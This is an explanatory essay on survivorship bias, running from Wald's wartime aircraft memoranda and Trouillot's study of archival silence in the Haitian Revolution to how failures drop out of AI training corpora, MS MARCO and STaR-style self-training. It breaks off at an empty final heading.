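# Survivorship bias in what AI systems and their builders learn about what works

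## How a record of survivors misleads

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about all cases from those that passed a selection process. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives the example of a study of trauma-unit patients that overlooks the people who died on the way there. Such a study can be right about every patient on the ward and still reach a wrong conclusion about injuries in general.

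Survivorship bias matters for AI because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from written records of what people tried, and those records tend to preserve successes better than failures. The researchers who build the models and try to make them safe also rely on incomplete records. The harm from these gaps depends on how the failures went missing and what else people know about them. The best-known analysis of such a problem, from 1943, concerned aircraft.

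### Wald's missing planes

During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked for the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that solved problems for the US military. In 1943 he wrote eight memoranda on how to estimate a plane's chance of surviving a hit using data only from the planes that came back. The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.

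Wald started from the number of planes that went into combat and the numbers that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. Suppose that enemy fire causes all the losses and that a plane has the same chance, q, of surviving each hit. Of the planes that took two hits, a fraction q² returned. Dividing the number of returning planes with two hits by q² therefore gives the number that took two hits in the first place, lost planes included. The same division works for any number of hits, and the results must add up to all the planes that did not come home untouched:

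a₁/q + a₂/q² + … + aₙ/qⁿ = 1 − a₀

Here aᵢ is the share of all departing planes that returned with i hits, and q is the only unknown. In one of Wald's examples, 400 planes set out and 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Without any inspection of the 41 lost planes, the equation gives q = 0.85, so a hit brings a plane down 15% of the time.

The fifth memorandum addresses the harder question of which parts of the plane are vulnerable. Wald showed that the holes in returning planes are not enough to answer it. If they are all in one area, the enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. He needed another source of information about where hits fall, so he proposed calculating it from the dispersion of the guns, or firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they struck. In his worked example, he assumed that each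 part receives hits in proportion to its area. Under that assumption, if a part has fewer holes on the returning planes than its area would predict, hits there must often be fatal.

| Part | Share of the plane's area | Share of holes on returning planes | Chance that a hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
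| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The chance of surviving an engine hit is the overall survival chance multiplied by the ratio of the two shares, 0.85 × 0.193/0.269 = 0.61, which leaves a 39% chance of loss. An officer who put armour where the most holes were would have chosen the fuselage, which had 78 of the 202 holes, but only one hit in twenty there is fatal.

Wald also asked what follows if q is not constant, since damage might weaken a plane. The data then no longer give a single answer, so he calculated limits. In one example he assumed that the chance of surviving each further hit is between 80% and 90% of the chance for the hit before. The probability of surviving two hits then lies between 64% and 76%. Fe (2022), in *Gone with the Planes*, sees this as an early case of partial identification, the economist Charles Manski's later term for reporting the range of answers that the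 data and the stated assumptions allow. The approach suits records with missing failures well, because people often know roughly how lopsided a record is, but almost never exactly.

In the more dramatic popular version of the story, air force commanders find most of the damage on the fuselage and plan to armour it. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit there were lost, and they take his advice. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, looked for evidence of this and found only the memoranda, which are highly technical, and two vague mentions in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, the group's director. He recommends Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego's 1984 guide to the memoranda, which works through Wald's equations and one of his examples. The numbers in that example, like those above, are hypothetical.

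Casselman later softened his verdict after a colleague pointed him to a further note by Wallis. In that note, quoted by Conversable Economist, Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald's reasoning started from the opposite premise. The note supports the core of the story, though Wallis wrote it almost forty years later. Casselman also slightly overstated his case in saying that Wald had nothing to say on what the military should do. Wald wrote in the eighth memorandum that conclusions like his "can be used as guides for locating protective armor". There is no record of the confrontation or of what the air force did next, but analysts did apply the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars, according to CNA.

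The familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots is newer still. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to Cameron Moll, a web designer who needed a slide for his talks around 2005 and put made-up dots on an outline he had, probably of a transport plane. The version on Wikipedia came in 2016. It shows no dots on the engines, as if every hit there were fatal. That is an exaggeration, according to the forum post *The famous survivorship bias image is a “loose reconstruction”*. In Wald's hypothetical tables, the highest chance that a hit downs the plane is 53%, for a 20-millimetre cannon shell that strikes an engine.

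The memoranda themselves survived a selection. Around 1980 Wallis gave a box of the group's old papers to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses. DePoy told Casselman that he read everything, judged most of it not worth preserving and kept only the package by Wald.

### Survivorship bias and its near relatives

We want to know P(X), the probability of an outcome X among all attempts, but the record gives us P(X | recorded), the probability of X among the attempts that someone wrote down and kept. Survivorship bias is the mistake of using P(X | recorded) as an estimate of P(X). The two are equal only when attempts with outcome X are as likely to be recorded as attempts without it. Statisticians class survivorship bias as a kind of selection bias, the general name for errors that come from unrepresentative samples. Here, success, or something tied to it, determines which cases remain in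 the sample.

Outcome bias is different from survivorship bias, although the two often occur together. It means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew at the time. Someone who bets a house on a coin toss and wins has still made a bad decision, and a friend who admires that decision shows outcome bias even if the friend knows all the facts. A complete list of such bets would correct survivorship bias because it would include the losers, but people could still admire the winners' decisions.

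Some kinds of missing data are also more harmful than others. Data are censored when statisticians know that a case exists but not how it ended. If a patient moves abroad two years into a drug trial, the researchers still know that she enrolled and lived at least two years, and standard methods use both facts. Truncation is worse because the case itself is unknown. The patient appears in no file, and nobody can tell how many others like her there are.

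Wald's problem was closer to censoring. He did not know where the lost planes had been hit, but he knew how many planes had set out, and his equation depends on that number. Without it, q could be almost anything, since 359 planes could have returned from a raid of 400 or of 4,000. For most human undertakings, we lack even that number. Nobody keeps a list of the companies people tried to start, or of the experiments laboratories dropped after a bad month.

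### The recording ratio

A short calculation shows how far a record can mislead. Let p be the true success rate, s the chance that a success enters the record and f the chance that a failure does. Recorded successes then make up a share p × s of all attempts, and recorded failures a share (1 − p) × f. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of success within the record:

recorded odds = p/(1 − p) × s/f = true odds × recording ratio

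Odds here are successes per failure, so a success rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The recording ratio, s/f, is the chance that a success enters the record divided by the chance that a failure does.

If something works 20% of the time, 100 attempts will produce, on average, 20 successes and 80 failures. If successes have an 80% chance of entering the record and failures a 10% chance, a recording ratio of 8, the record will hold about 16 successes and 8 failures. A reader who trusts the record will think the thing works two thirds of the time instead of one fifth. The odds of success in the record are the true odds multiplied by the recording ratio, or 1/4 × 8 = 2.

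Collecting more records of the same kind does not correct the bias. A million attempts under the same conditions would also yield a record in which two thirds succeed, and the reader would only be more confident in that figure. Recording a smaller fraction of all attempts does not necessarily change the result either. If successes had an 8% chance of entering the record and failures 1%, the share would still be two thirds. The ratio can also fall below one, which means that failures are more likely to be recorded than successes. Newspapers report crashes and ignore safe landings, so someone who knew about flying only from newspapers would think it far more dangerous than it is.

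A reader who knows the recording ratio can correct the recorded odds by dividing them by it. One who knows it only roughly can still calculate limits, as Wald did. If the ratio in the example is between 4 and 16, the true odds are between 1 to 2 and 1 to 8, and the true success rate is between 33% and 11%. That range is wide, but all of it is well below the recorded two thirds. The ratio cannot come from the record itself, though. As with the distribution of hits over the plane, someone has to find it another way, for instance by following a full list of attempts from the start.

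People often care less about how well a strategy works than about whether it works better than another, and a skewed record can still show that. Suppose strategy A succeeds 20% of the time and strategy B 50%, and that for both, a success is 8 times as likely to be recorded as a failure. The record will show A succeeding 67% of the time and B 89%. Both figures are far too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 22, but B still comes out ahead. The odds ratio, which is B's odds of success divided by A's, is also unchanged. The true ratio is 1 divided by 1/4, and the recorded ratio is 8 divided by 2. Both equal 4 because the factor of 8 multiplies both odds and cancels. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, where they deliberately sample a much larger share of the people who have a disease than of the people who do not, and compare how often each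 group was exposed to some hazard.

The cancellation fails when the recording ratio differs between strategies. Suppose strategy C succeeds 30% of the time and has a recording ratio of 8, while A succeeds 20% of the time and now has a ratio of 40 because only 2% of its failures leave a trace. In the record, C succeeds 77% of the time and A 91%, so the worse strategy looks better. In general, the recorded odds ratio equals the true odds ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two recording ratios, so the ranking reverses when the worse strategy's advantage in recording ratio is larger than the better strategy's advantage in true odds.

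If failing at a strategy ruins people, few of those who failed are left to describe it, which is one reason risky strategies can look good among survivors. Science has a similar problem called publication bias, the tendency for a study's result to affect whether it is published. This bias may be stronger for some treatments or theories than for others.

If the record contains no failures, every strategy in it appears to succeed 100% of the time, leaving only the number of successes to compare. That number depends heavily on how many people tried each strategy. Suppose 10,000 people try a strategy that works 5% of the time, 100 people try one that works half the time, and 80% of the successes enter the record. The record will then contain 400 successes for the worse strategy and 40 for the better one.

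### What a language model learns from the record

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it to predict text, using a body of text called the training corpus. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the values to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Over trillions of tokens, the model's predictions move towards the patterns in the corpus. Developers then train the model further to shape how it behaves, a stage called post-training. They use example answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming problems.

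Predicting the corpus well means matching P(X | recorded). Suppose a corpus describes two successes for every failure, as in the first example, and a passage breaks off just before the result. With no other clues, the best prediction is a two-thirds chance of success. A model that predicted 20%, the true rate, would do worse in training, and training would push its prediction up toward two thirds.

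The model won't necessarily answer "two thirds" when a user asks how often the thing works. A large corpus also contains insurance tables, surveys of business failures and many essays about Wald's planes, so a model could in principle learn the correction along with the skew. Post-training might strengthen that correction, or weaken it if raters prefer encouraging answers. When a computer checks the model's own attempts at a task, the failures count in full, but this works only where a computer can tell success from failure within a reasonable time, as it can for a piece of code but not for the decision to open a restaurant.

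## How archives come to leave people and events out

The recording ratio measures how lopsided a record is but does not explain how it got that way. Historians have to ask how, because much of what they know about the past comes from papers that somebody decided to write and somebody else decided to keep. When people, events or outcomes that existed are missing from a record, their absence is called archival silence.

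In *Silencing the Past*, the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) argued that silences enter history at four moments. People make sources by writing something down or leaving some other trace. Institutions and collectors assemble the sources into archives. Writers retrieve facts from the archives and build narratives. Finally, people decide which narratives matter. Trouillot separated these moments because silences that arise at different moments need different remedies, though he did not think that events pass through them one at a time.

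### The colonel and the palace

His main example is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, a soldier of the Haitian Revolution. In August 1791, enslaved people in the French Caribbean colony of Saint-Domingue began an uprising that ended slavery there and, in 1804, created the independent state of Haiti. Sans Souci, an enslaved man probably from the Congo, commanded a rebel camp by October 1791 and was a colonel under General Henry Christophe by 1802. That year Napoleon sent an army with secret orders to restore slavery. Christophe surrendered and joined the French. Sans Souci rebelled again in July and held out in the northern mountains against both the French and his former comrades. The French commander, Charles Leclerc, wrote that he lost 400 men in a single day of the September offensive against Sans Souci.

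When Christophe changed sides again that autumn, Sans Souci refused to serve under a man he considered a traitor. Christophe invited him to a meeting, where Christophe's soldiers killed him with bayonets. About ten years later Christophe, by then king of northern Haiti, built a palace near the spot and named it Sans Souci.

The omission of Colonel Sans Souci began with the sources. Christophe had his portrait painted, but no known picture shows Sans Souci, and most of the people who fought beside Sans Souci could not write. Trouillot also explains that Caribbean planters often did not enter a newborn in the plantation register until the child seemed likely to live, since so many infants died and an entry was easy to add later. They were not trying to hide births, which affected their supply of labour. But infant mortality calculated from such a register will be too low, because babies who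 died early are the least likely to be in it.

The next stage was the archive. Donatien Rochambeau, Leclerc's successor, preserved papers from the campaign. They contain more than fifty entries about Philibert Fressinet, a minor French general, eleven about Christophe, and one about Sans Souci, who forced both armies to change their tactics. These counts are a rough measure, because a French general who wrote letters and received orders was bound to appear often in French army files, while Sans Souci spent less than a month on the French side. But those same circumstances produced the skew without anyone having to decide to leave Sans Souci out. Fressinet is the easiest of the three men to find in these papers even though the French lost the war, which doesn't fit the saying that winners write history.

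Even so, Trouillot pieced together a short biography of Sans Souci from memoirs and other published works. Some of these had mentioned, as early as the late eighteenth century, that he was an early leader of the uprising. Earlier historians could have read the same works, but they usually left out his rank, his origins and even his first name. He fitted badly into their story of a war between the French and the revolutionaries because he fought both sides.

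Later writers could also discuss Christophe's palace, Sans Souci, which was more conspicuous than the dead colonel of the same name. Jonathan Brown, an American physician who visited Haiti about a decade after Christophe's death, traced the palace's name to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam. Christophe's biographer Hubert Cole knew about the colonel but still treated the shared name as a coincidence. Educated Haitians know about the colonel's murder, but many would rather not dwell on it because it undermines the story of a united fight for freedom.

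### Why more of the same documents do not help

The losses that Trouillot describes fall more heavily on people with less power, whereas a fire that destroys half an archive at random leaves the recording ratio as it was. People who could write, employ a clerk or commission a portrait were more likely to enter the record, whatever else they did. A historian who found ten more boxes of French army letters would learn much more about Fressinet and perhaps a little more about Sans Souci. Trouillot welcomed neglected kinds of sources, such as diaries and images, but he doubted that more facts would produce better history by themselves.

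The recording ratio also assumes that people described events correctly when they recorded them, which they often did not. *An Unthinkable History*, the third chapter of Trouillot's book, examines how Caribbean planters wrote about resistance. They mentioned it often but explained each case separately: one slave ran away because his master mistreated him, another because he was hungry, and a third poisoned her mistress out of jealousy. A reader could read a thousand such entries without finding a rebellion. In 1790 a colonist in Saint-Domingue assured his wife in France that a revolt was impossible. When news of the uprising reached Paris the next year, the politician Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of an anti-slavery society, told the French assembly that the news had to be false because fifty thousand slaves could not gather so quickly or act together.

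Once the news was beyond doubt, politicians credited the revolt in Saint-Domingue to royalists, republicans, the British or anyone else except the slaves. Trouillot found the same habits in historians writing up to two centuries later. General works left the revolution out. A Penguin dictionary of modern history covering 1789 to 1945, for example, had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue. Specialists could not ignore the revolution, but many of them looked for outside agitators or broke it up into small incidents with separate causes. A shortage of documents does not explain this, because France left extensive records of its colonies and lost more men in Saint-Domingue than at Waterloo.

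Trouillot's evidence that Europeans did not expect a revolution like Haiti's is more convincing than his claim that they *could not* have conceived of one. He quotes a passage about when a black Spartacus will appear, from a famous French history of colonialism, but treats it as a rhetorical warning. He also names a French official, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, who publicly discussed an armed slave revolt before it happened, but treats this as perhaps the only case of its kind. Racism and self-interest might explain most of the disbelief even if Europeans were able to imagine such a revolution.

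The Haitian Revolution has since become less neglected. The historian Jeremy Popkin describes new interest in it and new scholarship that complicates some assumptions, including some that Haitians cherish.

### Working with what is left

Historians can use a record in ways its maker never intended. Planters who insisted that their slaves were content also passed laws to stop them from resisting, which they would not have needed if slaves never resisted. In one of their first negotiations with French representatives, the rebels asked for three days a week to work their own gardens and an end to the whip. Those demands are good evidence that the rebels had aims of their own, but historians who credit outside agitators have tended to overlook them. An enemy's letters can also be useful in this way, though they need care. Leclerc had no motive to flatter Sans Souci, but he did have a motive to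 make him sound formidable when explaining his losses to Napoleon.

Archives contain almost nothing about many people. *Venus in Two Acts*, by the literary scholar Saidiya Hartman (2008), discusses a girl who died on the slave ship *Recovery*. In 1792 a British court tried the captain, John Kimber, for the murder of two girls on board. Most of the trial concerned the other girl. When Kimber's lawyer asked the ship's surgeon whether there had also been a girl named Venus, the surgeon said yes but could tell the court almost nothing about her. The jury acquitted Kimber on both charges. Her captors had given her the name "Venus". Hartman points out that no autobiography survives from any woman who made the Atlantic crossing as a captive.

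Hartman had wanted to write a scene in which the two girls comfort each other. She sketches what it might have contained, but explains that she gave it up because it would have gone beyond anything in the archive and because she came to think its main purpose was to console herself. In her method, which she calls critical fabulation, the writer starts from archival research, rearranges the events, tells them from conflicting points of view, and uses the conditional for what might have happened. The method also requires restraint, which she defines as "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure". Hartman admits that it produces no new facts about Venus, but it is valuable to historians because the reader can always tell the evidence from the conjecture.

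Archivists can act earlier, while the people who might go unrecorded are still alive. Archives began in earnest to document people outside governments and elites only with the social history of the 1960s, according to *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020). From the 1970s, minority groups in English-speaking countries set up community archives, in which people own the records of their own lives and decide how to describe them. One example, Britain's Black Cultural Archive, dates from 1981. Some archivists object that the quality of a collection falls as more people contribute to it.

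Archivists should not try to fill every gap in the record. At the end of the Second World War, Gestapo officers burned their records to avoid prosecution, and historians have good reason to reconstruct what they can. But people also withhold records for legitimate reasons. Mukurtu, a system for managing digital collections, lets Indigenous communities flag sensitive material and choose who may see it. Archivists sometimes discard papers to protect someone's privacy.

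### What a silence can prove

One objection is that if a missing document can be a sign of suppression, a historian can explain away the lack of evidence for any story. Trouillot replies that history has rules of evidence and that physical traces limit what anyone can claim. He imagines publishing an account of American troops massacring five hundred Gypsies in a German prison, supported by invented Soviet and German documents. This would be a fake rather than fiction, because it claims to be true and breaks the rules for such claims. His reply addresses forged evidence, but it doesn't settle what to conclude when documents are missing.

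When a source doesn't mention an event, historians usually ask whether its writer would have known about the event and, if so, would have mentioned it. Trouillot reasons this way about the supposed link between Christophe's palace in Haiti and Frederick's palace at Potsdam. Karl Ritter, a German-speaking geographer, visited Christophe's palace eight days after the king's death. He drew it, described it in detail and repeatedly called its features European. He was with other white visitors, and he wrote that every white person in Haiti was talking about the palace at the time. Yet he never mentioned Frederick's palace. Trouillot considers this the strongest evidence against a close connection.

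A record's silence is evidence against an event only to the extent that silence would be less likely if the event had happened. Suppose that Ritter would have mentioned a real connection four times out of five. His silence then had a 20% chance if the connection was real and a 100% chance if it was not, so it cuts the odds of a connection to a fifth of what they were. Now suppose that a French officer would have written down a rebel's political aims only one time in fifty. His silence had a 98% chance if the rebel had such aims and a 100% chance if he had none, so it cuts the odds that he had them by only 2%. The more a record leaves out, the less we can infer from its gaps, and this applies equally to historians who conclude that nothing happened and to those who conclude that somebody covered it up.

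Trouillot's own conclusions vary in strength by this standard. He has direct evidence that Sans Souci fought the French, including letters from French generals. His suggestion that Christophe named the palace in a ritual to absorb his dead enemy is a reasonable guess with much less evidence behind it. In a founding legend of the West African kingdom of Dahomey, a conqueror builds a palace over the body of a defeated ruler and names it after him. Trouillot thinks Christophe probably knew the story because he had many soldiers from Dahomey and admired them.

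### Estimating how many books are lost

Sometimes the survivors are enough to estimate how much is missing. Ecologists do this when they survey a forest, because the number of species they see only once or twice indicates how many they have not seen at all. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, applied the idea to medieval heroic and chivalric fiction, such as the romances about King Arthur. They treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript, whole or fragmentary, as a sighting. Their main tool was the Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, who was one of the team:

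unseen works ≈ f₁²/(2 × f₂)

The formula f₁²/(2f₂) estimates the number of lost works, where f₁ is the number of works that survive in exactly one copy and f₂ is the number that survive in exactly two. Suppose we know of 50 works, of which 20 survive in one copy, 10 in two and 20 in three or more. The formula gives 20²/(2 × 10) = 20 lost works, so about 70 once existed and 71% of them survive. If only 10 works survived in one copy and 20 in two, the estimate would fall to 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5, because when few works survive in only one copy, probably few have been lost.

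The formula follows from assuming that copies survive independently and that every work has m surviving copies on average. The numbers of works with none, one and two copies are then in the proportions 1 : m : m²/2. In the first example, half as many works have two copies as have one, so m/2 is one half and m is 1. There should therefore be as many works with no copies as with one, which is 20. Real works differ in popularity, which tends to make the true number of lost works higher than the formula gives, so the estimate is a lower limit.

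Kestemont and colleagues counted 799 works in 3,648 manuscripts across six languages. Of these, 326 survive in one copy and 143 in two, so the formula gives about 372 lost works and an original total of about 1,170. By this estimate, 68% of the works survive, with a 95% range of roughly 63% to 74%.

| Language | Works known | In one copy | In two copies | Works surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
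|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 39% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49% | 8% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 54% | 5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77% | 17% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79% | 15% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81% | 19% |
| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 68% | 9% |

The table also shows why 68% is probably too high. The six separate estimates add up to about 1,290 original works rather than the pooled estimate of 1,170, which would put survival at 62%. The pooled calculation treats a rare English romance and a rare Irish one as equally likely to survive, and ignoring such differences lowers the estimated loss. The chances of survival surely differ within each language too.

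For manuscripts, the team calculated how many more they would have to find before every lost work turned up at least once. Adding that number to the known manuscripts gave an original total of about 40,600, of which 9% survive. This estimate is less direct than the one for works, but it agrees fairly well with earlier research on the Holy Roman Empire, in which book historians looked for the volumes listed in medieval library catalogues and found about 7% of ordinary manuscripts.

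The number of works lost depends on how copies were spread among them as well as on how many copies were destroyed. Suppose ten medieval works have 100 copies between them, and each copy has a 10% chance of surviving. If every work has ten copies, six or seven works should survive. If one work has 91 copies and the others have one each, only about two should survive, and a later reader would think medieval taste was narrower than it was. Kestemont and colleagues found that copies were spread much more evenly among Irish and Icelandic works than among French ones, which may be why Irish and Icelandic literature lost a smaller share of its works.

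Several of the method's assumptions could fail. Scholars must be able to tell which fragments belong together, because listing two pieces of one romance as separate works raises f₁, and the estimate grows with the square of f₁. Copies must also survive more or less independently, but a fire can destroy a whole library at once. The team replied that specific works rarely clustered in specific libraries, and that the lower limit holds under some kinds of clustering.

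Estimates of lost works are also less reliable when the collection is small. In 2025, Macedo's *Modeling the Invisible* applied the method to 23 chivalric works from Spain and Portugal and estimated that about 54 had once existed. For the works in Castilian alone, the estimate was over 60, with an upper limit above 170. The Castilian works are a subset of the total, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong, which is unsurprising with so few manuscripts.

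The formula's most important limit is that it cannot account for works that had no chance of surviving. It uses the works that almost vanished to estimate how many did. Stories that were never written down, or whose copies were all burned by the authorities, add nothing to f₁ or f₂, so the estimate stays the same however many there were. Unseen-species methods therefore suit a literature that was copied many times and then mostly lost. They are much less useful for estimating how many babies are missing from a plantation register, or how many experiments a laboratory abandoned without writing them up.

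### What dataset builders could learn from archivists

Jo and Gebru studied archives to change how people collect data for machine learning. They argued that archivists had spent decades on problems that dataset builders were only starting to discuss, and that data collection should become its own specialism. They contrasted the "laissez-faire" collection of whatever is available online with curated archives, whose staff decide what to look for and what to turn away. Their case study was WebText, the training corpus for OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI built WebText by following links that Reddit users had voted for.

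They recommended that dataset builders begin with a mission statement for the collection instead of gathering whatever is convenient. They also recommended that smaller institutions share the costs of collecting and managing data, and that professional bodies be able to discipline members who break a code of ethics. Builders should have several people review the material, as the Hoover Archives at Stanford do, and record what they add and remove.

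A log of rejected documents is the most useful record for studying survivorship bias. Like Wald's count of departing planes, it would let later researchers see how many cases were lost during selection. It would also show what kinds of cases they were, but it would not help with failures that nobody had written about.

Curators have blind spots too, and professionally staffed archives neglected most of the population for a long time. A mission statement does not prevent that, but it gives outsiders something definite to criticise. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that careful review is also slow and expensive, and that technology companies may refuse to share data that earns them money.

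The proposal received some early attention, including a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, but there is little evidence that dataset builders have adopted it as a whole. Written descriptions of public datasets have become common, but that practice was influenced more by an earlier proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Jo and Gebru cited as a parallel to archivists' records. Logs of what builders considered and rejected seem to be much rarer.

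## How failures drop out of AI training data

The failures missing from a modern training corpus are hard to count without logs of rejected documents, but we can follow one failed attempt and see where it might disappear. Suppose a small company builds an app, attracts few customers and closes after a year. A language model can learn from this only if someone writes about it, the text stays online until a crawler (a program that copies web pages) saves it, and the corpus builders keep it when they filter for quality and remove duplicates.

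The overall recording ratio is the product of the ratios at these five stages, each calculated among the cases that passed the earlier stages. If successes were 1.5 times as likely as failures to pass each stage, the overall ratio would be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. That is close to the ratio of 8 that made a 20% success rate look like two thirds, though no single stage would look badly skewed. A stage that favours failures would offset some of this.

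### From the event to the corpus

The clearest evidence about the first stage comes from chemistry. According to the review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, chemists do not publish reactions that failed. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* describes the same gap in databases compiled from the literature, and cites earlier work warning that models trained only on successful reactions may propose unrealistic ways to make a molecule. Founders of failed companies sometimes publish frank accounts, but it is unclear what share do.

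The text also has to stay online until a crawler copies it. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* checked almost a million web pages from 2013 to 2023 and found that 25% had gone by October 2023, including 38% of those from 2013. These figures overstate the loss to training data, because Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that many corpora use, so the missing pages were still in the archive. But some text disappears quickly, which gives crawlers little time to copy it. Of the nearly 5 million tweets that Pew followed in 2023, 18% were no longer public a few months later, and half of those had gone within six days.

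Pew did not measure whether accounts of failure disappear sooner than accounts of success. *Do corporate websites' changes reflect firms' survival?* comes closer, reporting that inactive firms are more associated with dead websites. A failed company's website probably advertised the product and never explained why the company failed, but its disappearance removes evidence that someone tried. Readers need that evidence to calculate the base rate, or how often an outcome occurs among all attempts, recorded or not.

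Claims about the later stages rest mostly on plausible argument. Common Crawl copies only part of the web and gives priority to sites that many other sites link to. That probably favours successful companies, though famous failures attract links too.

Corpus builders also discard pages they consider low quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to pick out pages resembling those in WebText, the collection based on Reddit votes. Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus released in 2024, by keeping pages that a similar program rated as educational. Neither filter selects directly for success, but a polished case study seems more likely to pass than a bitter forum post full of typos. This is a guess, and the leading AI companies publish too little about their filters for outsiders to test it.

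Removing duplicates may increase failures' share of the training data. If fifty sites reprint a successful company's press release, deduplication can cut the fifty copies to one. But it does not remove fifty articles by different journalists who each tell the founder's story in their own words. Those retellings matter because a model generally recalls a fact more reliably the more often its training data mentions it. A failure that appears only once can therefore have little influence on the model.

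### Where the web records failures better

Much of the web is about things going wrong. Programmers file bug reports, customers complain, and engineers write post-mortems explaining outages. Almost nobody writes to report that a program ran normally. Suppose a software update works for 99% of users, and users with problems are 200 times as likely to post about it. There would be about 200 posts reporting problems for every 99 reporting success, so a model trained only on those posts would predict that the update fails for most users.

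The skew can reverse even within one field, so its direction has to be established subject by subject. People usually write bug reports about failures they hope somebody will fix. A programmer who abandons a design after a month has no such reason to write about it, and may prefer not to. A model trained on the web could therefore learn a lot about error messages but little about which projects are a bad idea to start. For the same reason, a model's answers may be too pessimistic about a household appliance and too optimistic about a career as a novelist.

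A failure that is included in the training data may still not serve as a warning, because a model learns to predict the next line of a wrong proof just as it does for a right one. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) notes that only the final stage of training uses negative examples, meaning outputs that are false, unsafe or otherwise undesirable and are treated as such.

### The discarded questions of MS MARCO

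Researchers can examine what the builders of MS MARCO, a widely used dataset of queries for training and testing search systems, left out. Human assessors saw each query with about ten passages that a single search system had found, and marked any that answered it. If none did, the builders left the query out of the ranking tasks, in which systems have to find the right passage. *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (Gupta and MacAvaney, 2022) could study these queries because another version of the dataset kept them. The excluded queries made up 38% of the training queries and 45% of the development set, which researchers commonly use for testing.

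Most of the dropped queries were good questions. Gupta and MacAvaney read 150 of them and judged only four to be ill-formed. For another 20, the assessors had overlooked a passage that answered the query. Gupta and MacAvaney then searched the same collection for answers to 50 of the remaining queries, using four ranking methods. Each method put an answer in its top ten for between 56% and 68% of the queries, and together they found answers to 35 of the 50. The surviving queries were also not typical, because the builders had dropped 47% of questions that asked for a number but only 28% of questions about places.

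Gupta and MacAvaney simulated stricter versions of the filtering to find out how it affects test scores. If the assessors had looked at only the first passage for each query, 8,192 of the 55,542 surviving queries would have remained. A system scores 1 on a query if it ranks a correct passage first, 1/2 if it ranks one second and so on, and 0 if no correct passage is in its top ten. monoT5, the best of four systems, averaged 0.332 on the strictly filtered queries and 0.365 on the full set. BM25, an older method based on matching words, averaged 0.174 and 0.187.

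Here the filter made systems look worse, although survivorship bias usually makes them look better. The order of the four systems did not change, which fits the earlier point that a skewed record can still rank strategies correctly. But this was an easy test, because the systems were so far apart.

The filtering also affected what models learned. Gupta and MacAvaney trained monoT5 using only queries whose answer was in the first passage shown. The version released by monoT5's developers had learned from the whole training set. Gupta and MacAvaney's version did up to 9.9% worse than the released one on tests with more complete annotations, and up to 3.5% worse on an unrelated collection. This suggests that the discarded queries would have been useful, but that is an extrapolation, because the experiment removed more queries rather than restoring the missing ones. Gupta and MacAvaney also did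 not train the released version themselves, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap.

The second version of MS MARCO lost even more. Its builders discarded 65% of the queries, because web pages had changed in the meantime and because they divided the pages into passages differently.

### Training on a model's own successes

Failures can also drop out in post-training. Developers often have a model attempt many problems, check the attempts and train it on the ones that succeeded. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early version of this loop for language models, and it draws on an older method called Expert Iteration.

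In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a model sees a few examples of worked reasoning, then writes out its own reasoning and answers for thousands of questions. A program keeps only the attempts that reached the correct answer. The researchers fine-tune the original model on these attempts, use the improved model to produce a new batch, and repeat until the model stops improving.

A model trained only on its own successful attempts stops improving when it can't solve any new problems, because failed attempts add nothing to the next round of training. Zelikman and colleagues partly solved this with a step they called rationalization. When the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and added that reasoning to the training data without the hint. With this step, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, close to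 the 73.0% of a model thirty times its size.

Rationalization gives the model good reasoning that leads to the answer but leaves out the bad reasoning it produced the first time. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that this sort of training never explicitly penalises an error the model keeps making in its rejected attempts. The error becomes less likely only indirectly, when training raises the probability of something else. If every approach the model tries on a problem fails, it is just as likely to try the same approaches next time.

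The kept attempts are a biased sample. The common-sense test has five options per question, so a random guess is right one time in five, and some poor reasoning is kept because it happened to reach the correct answer. Hard problems are also underrepresented. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), a model made 192 attempts at each of 100 number problems, such as counting or adding up the integers that remain after a series of filters. The 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 successful attempts in the training set, or 7%.

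### Penalising the failures

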